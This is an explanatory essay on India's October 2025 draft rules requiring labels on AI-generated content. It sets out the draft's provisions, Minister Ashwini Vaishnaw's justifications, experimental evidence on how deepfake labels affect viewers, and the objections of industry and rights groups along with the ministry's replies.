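# Ashwini Vaishnaw's defence of India's October 2025 draft rules on labelling AI-generated content

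## What did the October 2025 draft require?

On 22 October 2025, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published draft rules that would require online services to label realistic content generated or altered by computer. Ashwini Vaishnaw, MeitY's minister, publicly defended the proposal. It was aimed mainly at deepfakes, which are convincing but false synthetic recordings or images of people or events, but it covered much other content too.

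MeitY issued an explanatory note with the draft. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates summarises the concerns in the note as misinformation, reputational damage, election interference and financial fraud. According to Daily Excelsior's *Govt Proposes Tweaks In IT Rules; Moots Labelling, Markers For AI-Generated Content*, the ministry's stated aim was to enable users to tell synthetic content from authentic content.

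### The legal setting

The draft would have amended MeitY's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (2021), or IT Rules, which the government made under the Information Technology Act of 2000. Section 87 of that Act lets the central government make rules by publishing them in the official gazette. Under the wording in the legal database Indian Kanoon's *Section 87 in The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000), the government must then lay the rules before both Houses of Parliament for thirty days of session, and they stand unless both Houses agree to change or annul them. Unlike a bill, such rules need no vote in Parliament to take effect. Parliament seldom tries to annul them. PRS Legislative Research's *Parliament to examine rules notified by the government*, written in 2012 when a member had moved to annul the predecessor of the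 IT Rules, described such actions as "quite rare".

The IT Rules bind intermediaries, meaning services that store or pass on other people's content. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* lists telecom and internet providers, online marketplaces, search engines and social media sites as intermediaries. Section 79 of the Act shields them from liability for what their users post, a protection lawyers call safe harbour, if they meet the conditions given in Indian Kanoon's *Section 79 in The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000). Roughly, an intermediary must not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify what is in it. It must also observe due diligence and follow the central government's guidelines, which are the IT Rules.

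The threat of losing safe harbour makes platforms comply. Under rule 7, as worded in itlaw.in's *IT Rules 2021* (2021), an intermediary that fails to observe the rules loses the exemption and becomes liable under whatever other law applies. The draft contained no fines because it did not need them. Even after a platform loses safe harbour, someone presumably still has to show that a particular post broke a particular law before the platform is liable for it. But a service with millions of users cannot easily tell which posts those will be, and the easiest response is to take down anything doubtful. Some early evidence of this comes from PRS Legislative Research, which reported in 2012 that the Centre for Internet and Society, a group in Bangalore, had sent fake complaints to intermediaries and found that some of them removed harmless material.

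### Advisories before the draft

Before proposing these rules, MeitY tried the softer approach of issuing advisories. In November 2023, after a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna spread on social media, it urged platforms to identify such content and remove it within 36 hours of a report, according to Fox Mandal's *MeitY Asks Social Media Intermediaries to Identify Deepfakes*. Vaishnaw announced that month that the government would write regulations specifically on deepfakes, but JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023) noted in December that no draft had followed. MeitY issued another advisory on 26 December. Its written answer to Parliament, *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024), said the advisory directed platforms to bring their terms of use into line with the IT Rules and warned those that did not about safe harbour.

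On 1 March 2024 MeitY told platforms to get government approval before deploying unreliable or under-tested AI models. Two weeks later it dropped that demand but kept a milder one, that platforms mark AI-generated content with labels, identifiers or metadata (data in a file that records how, or with which tool, it was made). The law firm JSA, in *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), doubted that the advisory was binding, because its legal basis was unclear. The October 2025 draft would have removed that doubt for labelling by writing the requirement into the IT Rules.

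### What counted as synthetic

MeitY's draft *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* proposed five additions to the IT Rules. One defined "synthetically generated information" (SGI) as information artificially or algorithmically created or altered, using a computer, so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true".

The definition does not require the use of AI, an intention to deceive or harm to anyone. It also extends beyond pictures and sound. Nishith Desai Associates read "information" as broad enough to include text, even text merely run through autocorrect, and photographs with a filter. An obvious parody probably falls outside the definition, because no reasonable viewer would take it for real, but satire and re-enactments are harder to classify. The March 2024 advisory had also covered text, as Business Today's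 *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) reported. But loose wording is a more serious problem in a condition of safe harbour than in an advisory of doubtful legal force, and the breadth of the definition became one of the main complaints against the draft.

A companion clause, rule 2(1A), provided that references in the IT Rules to information used to commit an unlawful act include SGI. This probably changed little, because the government had already told Parliament in another written answer, MeitY's *Initiatives to Counter Deepfake Technology* (2024), that the Act and its rules define offences without distinguishing between information made with AI and information that users make themselves. Platforms already had duties to remove unlawful deepfakes, and the draft added a duty to label SGI even when it is lawful.

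### The duty on tools, and the ten percent rule

Rule 3(3) of the draft applied to any intermediary offering a "computer resource" that "may enable, permit, or facilitate" the making or altering of SGI. A social network with a built-in face filter or voice changer fits this description. An online image generator seems to fit too, but only if its operator counts as an intermediary, which the draft left open. Nishith Desai Associates thought that generative AI models and platforms did not appear to carry comparable duties, which would be an odd result for a clause about generation tools. The draft also did not obviously cover software that a person runs at home, where no intermediary is involved.

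An intermediary covered by the rule had to mark every piece of SGI that people made with its tool. The duty is awkwardly worded. It first appears to allow a choice, requiring content to be "prominently labelled or embedded with a permanent unique metadata or identifier", but then adds that the "label, metadata or identifier" must be "visibly displayed or made audible in a prominent manner". Metadata normally sits in a file where software can read it but people cannot see it. On a literal reading, even perfect machine-readable metadata would not satisfy the rule unless the service also displayed it.

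The history of the sentence explains most of this. The March 2024 advisory, which Ahlawat & Associates' *MeitY revises advisory on AI and removes requirement of consent* quotes, used nearly the same words about labels and "permanent unique metadata", but its only condition was that they could be used to identify the content. MeitY seems to have taken that sentence, which allowed for hidden markers, and added a visibility requirement and a minimum size.

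The size was ten percent. For anything visual, the label had to cover at least a tenth of the surface area of the display. An image of 1920 by 1080 pixels has 2,073,600 pixels, so its label needs 207,360 of them:

- as a band across the full width, that is 108 pixels high
- as a square badge in a corner, about 455 pixels on each side
- on the same image turned upright, as on a phone, a full-width band 192 pixels high

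The label had to cover the same share of a small profile picture as of a cinema poster, however much of the image was synthetic. If someone altered one face in a crowd and the result looked authentic, the label still had to cover a tenth of the whole picture. The draft did not specify how long the label had to stay on screen in a video.

For audio, the disclosure had to come "during the initial ten percent of its duration". Nishith Desai Associates took this to mean that the disclosure must fill that entire period, so a ten-minute recording would start with a one-minute disclosure. "During" could also allow a short announcement within that period, which seems the more sensible reading, but the text doesn't rule out either. Although the definition of SGI covers text, the size rule mentions only visual displays and audio. AI-written text on a screen is presumably a visual display, but the draft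 did not specify how to measure a tenth of it.

Rule 3(3) also provided that the same intermediary "shall not enable the modification, suppression or removal" of the label or identifier. This duty applied only to the service, so a user who downloaded a labelled image and cropped it with other software would not breach the clause. But if a service offered both generation and ordinary editing, its crop tool might count as enabling removal, and the service would have to stop the tool from cutting into the label.

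### The duty on large platforms

Much synthetic content reaches a social network from somewhere else, and rule 3(3) did not cover a service that merely hosts it. Rule 4(1A) filled the gap for significant social media intermediaries, which are social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India. Before displaying or publishing anything, such a platform would have had to do the following:

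1. Require the user to declare whether the content is SGI.
2. Use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures", such as automated detection, to check the declaration, taking account of the content's nature, format and source.
3. If either the declaration or the check confirms that the content is synthetic, display it with a clear and prominent label or notice.

The platform would therefore have to label any content that a user declared to be AI-generated, and might also have to label content that the user said was not. The draft set no penalty for a false declaration, so the platform would have to detect it.

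This rule required only "an appropriate label or notice", with no ten percent minimum. Press coverage tended to merge the two duties. Nagar (2025), in *MeitY extends deadline for stakeholder comments on draft AI, deepfake content rules*, wrote that platforms like Facebook and YouTube would need to ensure that labels cover at least ten percent of the screen. Under the draft, that minimum applied to these platforms only for content that people made with the platforms' own tools. If a video was made elsewhere and then uploaded, the platform had to give it a prominent label, but of no fixed size.

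The draft was less clear about how much a platform had to achieve. The operative clause required reasonable measures, which suggests that a platform with a decent detector would comply even if the detector missed something. But the explanation at the end of the rule extended the platform's responsibility to ensuring that "no synthetically generated information is published without such declaration or label", which no detector can guarantee. Nishith Desai Associates asked whether installing the measures would be enough to meet the duty, and who would be liable when a tool made a mistake. The draft did not answer either question.

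This mattered more because of the enforcement proviso, which deemed a platform to have failed in due diligence if it "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" SGI that broke the rules. Due diligence is a condition of safe harbour under section 79, and a platform deemed to have failed could not argue that its systems were adequate overall. The outcome would therefore depend on what the platform knew. If a user flagged a post as AI-generated, the platform might "know" when the report arrived, or only once it had investigated and confirmed the report. Nishith Desai Associates raised this case and found the threshold unclear. Given that uncertainty, a cautious platform would assume it knew as soon as the report arrived.

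### The consultation, and a second amendment on the same day

MeitY asked for comments by 6 November 2025. Nagar reported that day that the ministry had extended the deadline to 13 November. The draft left the rules' start date blank.

On the day it published the draft, MeitY also notified a separate amendment to the IT Rules with the same title. That amendment, MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), was printed in the gazette as G.S.R. 775(E). Unlike the draft, it was final law, and it took effect on 15 November 2025. It rewrote rule 3(1)(d), which governs orders to take down unlawful content, and did not deal with labels. The change followed what Newslaundry's *Amendments to IT Rules on content takedown orders set to kick in* (2025) called a legal tussle between the government and Elon Musk's company X.

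Only a court, an officer of at least Joint Secretary rank or equivalent (or a Director where no such officer exists), or a specially authorised police officer of at least Deputy Inspector General rank could now issue such an order. The order had to give its legal basis and the exact location of the content, and a Secretary-level officer would review all orders every month. The government's press release, *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (Press Information Bureau, 2025), presented these changes as safeguards for proportionality, and as written they do restrain officials more than the old text did.

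The two documents overlap on one point, the legal protection of platforms that remove content. Section 79 gives certain intermediaries safe harbour only if they do not "select or modify" what they carry, so a platform that removes posts on its own judgment might seem to lose its protection. The old rule 3(1)(d) provided that such removals did not breach this condition. The final amendment, in force from 15 November, replaced the whole clause and left that assurance out. The draft on synthetic content included a substitute in rule 3(1)(b), covering platforms that remove prohibited material, including SGI, through their own reasonable efforts or after a complaint, but this was still only a proposal when the amendment took effect.

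Neither document shortened any takedown deadline. MeitY's consolidated text of the IT Rules, with the draft's insertions in place, still gave platforms 36 hours to act on a court or government order, 72 hours to resolve most requests to remove prohibited content, and 15 days to resolve other complaints. For nudity, sexual content and impersonation, including "artificially morphed images" of a person, the limit was 24 hours from that person's complaint. The draft set no deadline for platforms to act on unlabelled SGI once they knew of it. The draft that people commented on in November 2025 therefore did not propose the three-hour takedown limit, which arrived with the final rules in February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*.

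## How did Vaishnaw justify mandatory labels?

Vaishnaw's main reason for the draft was that people should be able to tell whether what they are looking at is synthetic. He told reporters this on 22 October 2025, the day MeitY published the proposal. Over the next four months he also spoke about democracy, trust in institutions and consent. Some of these reasons support mandatory labels much better than others.

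### The statements, from October 2025 to February 2026

Vaishnaw announced on Saturday 18 October that rules were coming. He was speaking at a conference in Delhi run by the television network NDTV, which The Pioneer's *Regulation on deepfakes soon, two semiconductor units operational now* (2025) described as a private event. According to NDTV's *India Will Have Deepfake Regulations Very Soon* (2025), he based his argument on a person's control over their own likeness, saying "your face and your voice should not be used in a harmful way". He did not object to AI as such. He said a recent video showing political leaders as children was funny and harmless, and that people should be encouraged to make such things. He also thought a law would fail without a technical solution, and mentioned a method from the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur that detects deepfakes with over 90 percent accuracy.

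Four days later, Vaishnaw shifted the emphasis to the viewer. He told reporters that there had been demands "in Parliament as well as many forums" "that something be done about deepfakes". He said people were using prominent people's images in ways that affected their personal lives and privacy. The government's steps were meant to let users know whether something is synthetic or real, because "it is important that users know what they are seeing". This account comes from the news agency PTI, printed in Telangana Today as *Indian govt proposes tighter rules to tackle deepfakes, mandates AI content labelling* (2025). In Business Standard, Aryan's *Mandatory labelling for AI-generated content coming soon* (2025) has "calls for action" instead of demands, and adds that the deepfakes "spread misconceptions".

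Answering questions in the lower house of Parliament on 3 December 2025, Vaishnaw said in English that "fake news is a threat to our democracy today", according to the uncorrected record (Lok Sabha, 2025). He then called, in Hindi, for strict action on fake news and AI-generated deepfakes on social media. He described only fake news as a threat to democracy in these remarks, but he would probably not insist on the distinction, since he had already called deepfakes a new threat to democracy in November 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *Deepfakes Have Emerged As New Threat To Democracy*. The distinction matters for labels because fake news does not need AI, and a label for synthetic content does nothing about a false story told with a real photograph.

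In the same answer, Vaishnaw said that consultation on the draft was continuing, almost three weeks after the deadline for comments. He spoke of a delicate balance between free speech and protecting democracy. He also described the 36-hour takedown limit as new, although the October amendments had not introduced it. Manickam Tagore, an MP from the opposition Congress party, complained of "zero data" in the minister's written reply and asked whether the government had punished even one major news channel or influential account for spreading fake news about opposition leaders or the farmers' movement. Vaishnaw replied that the government and the Press Council were looking at complaints, but gave no number. The Wire's *Fake news a threat to democracy, Ashwini Vaishnaw tells Lok Sabha* also noted the lack of data on government action.

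He told the upper house on 12 December that a broad legal framework against such content already existed, as News On AIR's *Govt Strengthens Framework Against Fake News* (2025) reported. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, he called for detection tools accurate enough to withstand judicial scrutiny, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister Vaishnaw says AI regulation must follow techno-legal approach* (2026).

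MeitY notified the final rules on 10 February 2026, and Vaishnaw spoke about deepfakes several times in the following fortnight, mostly at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi:

- On 16 February he shared a stage with Charles Rivkin, head of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios. Misinformation, disinformation and deepfakes "are attacking the foundation of our society", he said in the account of BestMediaInfo's *AI misinformation threatens trust and children, responsibility must follow free speech* (2026), and by the foundation he meant trust between institutions. Republic World's *In Talks With Over 30 Countries On Technical And Legal Solutions* (2026) reported another purpose for labels from the same conversation, which was to protect the "authenticity" of human creativity.
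- On 17 February he told a press briefing that India needed "a much stronger regulation on deepfakes", beyond what it already had, according to ThePrint's *Need much stronger regulation on deepfakes, talks on with industry* (2026). The final rules were a week old and not yet in force.
- On 20 February, the day they took effect, he came back to the viewer. "Watermarking is essential so that the user knows the nature of the information", he said at the summit's closing briefing, as quoted in Lokmat Times' *What is illegal offline is illegal online* (2026). He added that he had "not found anyone who has opposed it". He had just been talking about other countries' praise, so he may have meant foreign governments. It was not true of the consultation in India.
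- On 26 February he addressed a conference of digital news publishers. His principle there, in NDTV's *Fair Revenue Share For Content Creators A Must* (2026), was that nobody should make synthetic content out of another person's face, voice or personality unless that person agrees. His examples, in Lokmat Times' *Ashwini Vaishnaw Raises Alarm on Deepfakes, Seeks Mandatory Consent*, were fake videos of a famous news anchor and of an IT industry leader.

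A consent rule would prohibit a fake of a news anchor made without the anchor's consent, even if it was clearly labelled. A labelling rule would allow that fake but prohibit an unlabelled, realistic AI landscape, which requires nobody's consent. The October draft had no consent requirement, so the February speech to publishers is more an argument for a further law than a defence of labels.

### Who demanded what

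In his October remark about demands, Vaishnaw cited Parliament and unnamed forums, which wanted "something" done. He did not claim that users had asked for labels, and neither PTI nor Aryan reports him citing a survey. He came closest to claiming popular support on 26 February, when he said that the public was increasingly demanding stronger safeguards, as paraphrased in The Week's *Trust, consent, accountability* (2026).

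MeitY's explanatory note to the draft referred to concerns in both Houses of Parliament, according to Mondaq's *Drafting deepfake defences*. During the exchange on 3 December, the Speaker said that more than 25 members had submitted supplementary questions on fake news and social media. Two days later, a member introduced a separate bill to regulate the making and spread of deepfakes, listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Regulation of Deepfake Bill*. This parliamentary interest supports action of some kind, but it doesn't explain why the government should choose labels over removal, criminal penalties or a right to sue.

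Vaishnaw did not use surveys of Indian users, though some exist. In KPMG's *Trust attitudes and use of AI India snapshot* (2025), 87 percent of respondents wanted laws and action against AI-generated misinformation, and 71 percent were unsure whether they could trust online content because it might be AI-generated. These results are decent evidence for the worry behind the draft, but in the same survey 73 percent thought current safeguards were sufficient, and only 48 percent thought AI regulation was required.

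The closest question to labelling comes from Ipsos (2025), which found that 67 percent of Indians expected products and services that use AI to disclose it, compared with 79 percent across 30 countries. That question was about products and services, not videos that people post. After the fake video of Rashmika Mandanna in 2023, the polling platform LocalCircles asked specifically about deepfakes. Entrepreneur gives the sample as 32,000 people in 319 districts. According to Inc42's *Most Indians Want 24-Hour Deadline For Social Media Platforms To Remove Deepfakes*, 56 percent wanted platforms to be required to remove a deepfake within 24 hours of a complaint, a demand that labelling would not meet.

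### The argument in steps

Put in order, the case Vaishnaw made in October 2025 runs roughly like this:

1. Deepfakes harm people, above all when someone uses a prominent person's image.
2. Members of Parliament and others want the government to act.
3. Users have an interest in knowing whether content is synthetic.
4. A visible label lets them know.

Therefore the government should require labels.

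Vaishnaw's claim of harm is the easiest to support. PTI's report of 22 October mentioned misleading advertisements showing a fake arrest of the spiritual leader Sadhguru, which the Delhi High Court ordered Google to remove. The actors Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and Abhishek Bachchan had sued YouTube and Google that month over alleged deepfake videos and sought 4 crore rupees (40 million) in damages. Vaishnaw's own example in 2023, quoted in BOOM's *India plan to tackle deepfake accountability for creator and platform*, was a video during the Madhya Pradesh election in which the state's chief minister seemed to tell people they could vote for the opposition. On 23 January 2026 the Delhi High Court granted Akira Nandan interim protection against AI deepfakes. According to Hogan Lovells' *Akira Nandan v. Sambhawaami Studios LLP & Ors*, the order extends such protection to people who are not celebrities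 but have a "noticeable presence" in entertainment.

These cases fit what Vaishnaw said about prominent people. They are also the cases one would expect to hear about anyway, because famous people can afford to sue and newspapers write about them. They show that the harm happens, but give little evidence of how often it happens or how much of it falls on people who are not famous. Vaishnaw gave no count of deepfakes, victims or losses in the remarks above.

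The remedies in these cases don't fit the argument for labels well. In the Sadhguru and Nandan cases, the court ordered the material taken down, and the Bachchans sought money. If the injury is the use of a person's face in a video without permission, a label saying the video is synthetic corrects one false belief among viewers but doesn't remove the video.

### Would viewers know?

If someone made a video like the one from Madhya Pradesh and uploaded it to a large platform, declaring that it was AI-generated would defeat their purpose, and a false declaration would carry no penalty. Viewers would therefore see a label only if the tool had marked the video or the platform's detector caught it.

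The duty on tools could help a good deal here, because it does not rely on the uploader's honesty. But unnamed sources told PTI that with generators such as OpenAI's Sora or Google's Gemini, the obligation would arise only when someone posted a video for others to see, and would fall on the platform and the user. If MeitY read its draft that way, the duty on tools was a weaker safeguard than the wording suggests. Even a detector as good as the one Vaishnaw praised would miss some fakes. Labels would therefore appear most reliably on material whose makers are not trying to deceive anyone, including the funny video of political leaders that he wanted to encourage.

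The most favourable result for labels that do appear comes from two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), which found real but modest effects. People who saw a labelled post believed the claim implied by its AI-generated image less than people who saw the post without a label, by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. If beliefs follow a normal curve, an effect of that size moves the average viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 40th percentile. Stated willingness to share fell by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations.

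Impersonation is a harder test. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the second, participants watched a minute of apparently secret footage in which a fictional local official, John Carter, admits taking a bribe. Some saw an actor's real performance and some saw a face-swapped deepfake of it. A control group saw a version with slot-machine noise covering the incriminating words. Before the video, participants got no warning, a general warning that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video was a deepfake. Afterwards, they answered two questions on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes).

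| Video and warning | Is Carter guilty of a crime? | Is the video a deepfake? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 1.88 |
| Real, no warning | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| Real, general warning | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Real, specific warning | 1.29 | 0.97 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control. With the specific warning, the increase was 0.91, so the warning removed a bit over 60 percent of the effect. That share is rough because the groups had only 34 to 48 people each. The second column makes this more worrying for Vaishnaw's argument, because people who got the specific warning mostly accepted that the video was fake but on average still leaned towards guilty. When the real video carried the specific warning, the guilt rating was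 1.29 instead of 2.18, which suggests that a mistaken label could help someone who really had taken a bribe.

Clark and Lewandowsky raise a fair objection to their own experiment. Because Carter is fictional, participants had to judge a fake video inside a made-up story, and some may have treated it as a clue about how the story was meant to go. A viewer who sees a labelled fake of a real chief minister has other information to judge it by. Still, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026), which reports two later experiments, also found that a specific warning only partly reduced a deepfake's effect on judgements of guilt. The effect was larger when the deepfaked witness had an Indian accent than a British one, perhaps because participants spot fakes better in a familiar accent. This is a reason to be cautious about applying figures from British and American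 participants to India.

Labels may also change how people judge unlabelled content. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) noted in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* that earlier studies of image labels had tested only misleading AI images. They showed 1,354 people news posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, as intended. But participants became more susceptible to false claims with human-made images, and more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI images. They seem to have used the label to judge whether a claim was true, although it only indicates that the image is AI-generated.

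If that also holds for an unlabelled deepfake, the person who lies on the declaration benefits both by avoiding the label and because honest users' labels make the fake look more trustworthy. This is an extrapolation, since the result above concerns human-made images, but I see no obvious reason for an undetected fake to fare worse. The harm to accurate content extends to text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment on a representative sample of British adults, found that an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of what people read, with no significant difference between one-sided and balanced pieces.

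The case for labels is stronger if nobody expects them to stop people who are determined to deceive. Plenty of realistic synthetic content is lawful, such as an advertisement with an artificial presenter or a re-enactment of a historical event. Its makers have little reason to hide how they made it, and viewers often cannot tell by looking that it is synthetic. The argument that labels let "users know what they are seeing" is strongest for this kind of content. The 18 people in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups were wary of how labelling would work in practice, but considered it helpful for recognising AI images and avoiding deception.

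Labelling also requires less of a platform than removal does. A platform has to make something like a legal judgement to decide whether a video is defamatory or fraudulent, whereas whether it is synthetic is a factual question, though it may be hard to answer, and a labelled video can stay up. Many people who share a deepfake did not make it and do not want to deceive anyone. A label applied by the tool that made the video could reach them even if the original uploader lied, and the small drop in willingness to share suggests that some of them would reconsider.

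## What did critics object to, and what was the reply?

The companies and rights groups that commented on the draft mostly agreed that deepfakes were a real problem. They objected to how much content the draft covered, how large the label had to be and how much a platform would have to check. Some also thought the draft was unconstitutional or beyond the ministry's powers.

Most of the government's replies came from S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary and most senior civil servant. On 23 October 2025, a day after the draft appeared, he said "All that we are asking for is to label the content", as quoted in Rediff's *Creators told not to restrict AI content, only to label it* (2025). In December he told PTI that industry had not pushed back seriously and mainly wanted to know how much modification would trigger a label, Business Standard reported. He understated the opposition, since the Internet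 and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI) had told the ministry in November that the draft was "unimplementable", according to Aryan's *AI content norms unimplementable*.

### Routine edits

Nearly every critic objected to the definition of SGI, which covered anything altered by computer that "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". IAMAI pointed out that a colour-corrected photograph or a denoised audio track fits this description, although neither misleads anyone. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI, gave video compression and text summaries as further examples in its *Comments on the Draft Amendments* (2025). WITNESS, an international group that helps people use video to defend human rights, warned in its *Submission on the Draft Amendments* (2025) that labels would stigmatise the work of journalists and activists with little money, who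 rely on AI for captions and translation.

This objection is sound. A test of whether something looks authentic can't separate a fake from an improved original, because both look authentic. The critics proposed different repairs:

- BSA wanted to cover only content "intended or likely to mislead or cause harm", and to exempt content made inside business software.
- WITNESS wanted to cover content where automated processing materially affects the form or meaning, and where the result is intended or reasonably likely to mislead people about its origin or authenticity.
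- CUTS International, a consumer group, suggested "intended to appear authentic or true" in a submission by Banerjee (2025), in *Comments on the Draft amendments*. It also wanted to add "or any part thereof", so that the definition would clearly cover a real recording with a fake passage in it.

The CUTS wording would not solve the problem, since a photographer who corrects a picture's colours also intends it to appear authentic. It would also require platforms to work out what uploaders intended. The WITNESS wording is better because a platform can at least examine what a video appears to show and whether editing changed that.

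Krishnan conceded much of this point in December. He said that phones improve pictures automatically and that companies wanted an assurance that such enhancements would not count. He called this one of the "reasonable asks" that the ministry could accommodate. But he would not exempt every small edit. He argued that if someone uses AI to change two or three words in a real conversation, "it can make all the difference".

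Krishnan is right about this, and his example is a good reason to judge an edit by its effect on meaning. A colour correction can change every pixel in a photograph without changing what it shows, while replacing one word can reverse what a politician said. Krishnan and WITNESS therefore seem to have been fairly close on the definition, and MeitY exempted some routine edits in the final rules.

### The ten percent label

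The Indian Governance and Policy Project (IGAP), a think tank, called the ten percent rule excessive and without global precedent, according to Fazal (2025), in *IGAP flags overreach in MeitY’s draft deepfake regulations, warns of pre-emptive censorship*. In an interview with Rizwan (2025), in *Explained*, Alvin Antony of the compliance firm GovernAI said he thought the figure arbitrary, and gave the example of a filmmaker who uses AI for visual effects and has to put a label across every frame. The lawyer Makkar (2025), in *Critically Analysing the MeitY’s Proposed Amendments to the IT Rules 2021*, wrote that an artist might claim under copyright law that so large a label mutilates the work and violates the artist's moral rights.

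Nasscom, the technology industry's main trade body, objected more broadly that one-size-fits-all requirements could fall hardest on startups and small businesses. *India’s Tech Industry Urges MeitY to Adopt Flexible Rules* (Werner, 2025) summarises this position from a report in The Economic Times.

The claim about precedent mostly holds up against the two obvious comparisons, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act and China's labelling measures. Article 50 was then due to apply from August 2026. China's measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard.

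| | India's draft | EU, Article 50 | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of visible label | At least 10% of the display area | No fixed size | On images and video, text at least 5% as high as the shortest side |
| Hidden marking | Allowed, but the service must also display it | Required from providers of AI generators | Required in the file's metadata |
| Checks by platforms | Large platforms verify users' declarations | None under this article | Platforms check metadata and other signs, and label content as confirmed, possible or suspected AI |

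India was not the first country to prescribe a size for AI labels, since China already did. But China's rule sets the height of the text, which makes for a much smaller label. On an image of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the text must be 54 pixels high. Four square characters of that height cover 11,664 pixels, or about 0.6 percent of the image, whereas the Indian draft required 207,360 pixels, or 10 percent.

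The EU comparison also supports the critics on routine edits, because the EU's duty on AI providers does not cover standard editing or changes that leave the input substantially the same. WITNESS somewhat overstated the EU's leniency when it described art and satire as exempt. Article 50 still requires disclosure for evidently artistic or satirical deepfakes, but only in a way that does not spoil the work.

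Critics often presented platform verification as out of line with international practice. It does differ from the EU's Article 50, but China already required something similar, which weakens the objection. China's three grades of certainty also seem more honest than the Indian draft, under which a platform had to either label a post as synthetic or leave it unlabelled.

BSA wanted to drop the visible label and let companies use machine-readable marks instead. It recommended the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) standard, under which a file carries a signed record of how it was made and edited. BSA argued that people can easily remove visible labels, and that labels make Indian works less attractive than foreign ones. However, viewers would see machine-readable marks only if software displayed them, so BSA's proposal would not by itself achieve Vaishnaw's aim of informing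 users. WITNESS proposed a compromise that fits this aim better, in which an icon or other clear marking leads to the fuller record in the metadata.

Krishnan said labels should be "fairly prominent" and, in Rediff's paraphrase, impossible to delete. In his reported remarks, he did not explain why the figure was ten percent rather than, say, two. CUTS guessed that the ministry had chosen a large label to deter people from removing it.

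### Can platforms tell what is synthetic?

IAMAI's members include Google, Meta, Snapchat and Reddit. A person close to the association said the large platforms were most concerned about rule 4(1A), which would require them to check users' declarations. IAMAI said in its submission that verifying a declaration on every post was neither technically feasible nor legally sound (Sharma, 2025, *Draft deepfake rules not practical*).

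A platform can check a declaration by looking for a mark left by the tool that made the content, or by running a detector that looks for traces of AI generation in the content itself.

Marks work well when they are present, but a video without one might be real, come from an AI tool that doesn't mark its output, or have lost its mark. Many cameras and AI tools never add marks, and IGAP noted that metadata often disappears when someone uploads a file. It also said that no current marking technology is tamper-proof or works across all platforms.

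Detectors do worse on material unlike the real and synthetic examples they were trained on, such as the output of a new generator or a heavily compressed copy. Tattle (2025), a civic technology group, reported that image and video detectors could recognise only manipulated faces, and had trouble with low-quality files and unfamiliar real-world images. Audio detectors performed poorly on genuine recordings. WITNESS, which runs a rapid response service for suspected deepfakes, added that a detector can't show why someone used AI. For example, it may correctly find AI in a video whose maker used it only to clean up the sound.

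Even a fairly good detector makes many mistakes at the scale of a social network. Suppose users upload a million posts, of which 50,000 are synthetic, and the detector is right 90 percent of the time on both kinds. It will miss 5,000 synthetic posts and catch 45,000, but it will also flag 95,000 authentic ones, so about two thirds of the posts it flags will be real. A platform can set the detector to raise fewer false alarms, but then it will miss more fakes. IGAP pointed out that the draft gave users no way to appeal against a wrong label, which could seriously harm a journalist whose genuine footage was labelled synthetic.

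Krishnan replied on 20 January 2026 that social media platforms and the companies behind AI tools like ChatGPT would be responsible for complying. He said both are large technology firms with the know-how to implement labelling, according to Outlook Business' *AI Labelling Rules Nearing Finalisation*. After MeitY notified the final rules in February, he called labelling "technologically fairly easy to solve" in The Hindu's *Major opportunities for AI in jobs and governance* (2026). *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) reported a senior ministry official's argument that large platforms already do this kind of detection.

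This is a good answer for part of the draft. A company that runs an image generator knows that its output is synthetic and can label it without detecting anything. Large platforms can also read marks, run detectors and ask users for a declaration. But being able to run a detector doesn't make it accurate, and accuracy was IAMAI's main concern. The reply also didn't address the startups Nasscom was concerned about. Small intermediaries did not have to verify declarations but still had to label the output of their own tools.

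WITNESS wanted AI developers and deployers to mark content, and platforms only to preserve and display the marks. That would greatly reduce false alarms, since platforms would no longer guess whether content was AI-generated. But fakes made with tools that add no mark would go unlabelled, and those are probably the fakes that matter most.

### Does existing law already do the job?

IAMAI said that the Information Technology Act, the IT Rules and the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (India's criminal code) already covered synthetic content. It asked MeitY to stay neutral about technology and focus on removing unlawful material, whatever tool produced it. The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital rights group, noted that a government report on AI governance had reached much the same view of existing law earlier in 2025, according to CADE's *IFF issues initial statement on India’s draft information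 technology amendment rules, 2025*.

Tattle made the most useful version of this argument because it identified where enforcement fails. AI-generated nudes, for example, are already actionable under the Act and the criminal code. But police stations lack clear procedures for handling digital evidence, forensic laboratories are slow, and investigators struggle to prove in court who had custody of a file. Another rule would not fix these problems, and people who already break the law are unlikely to label their content.

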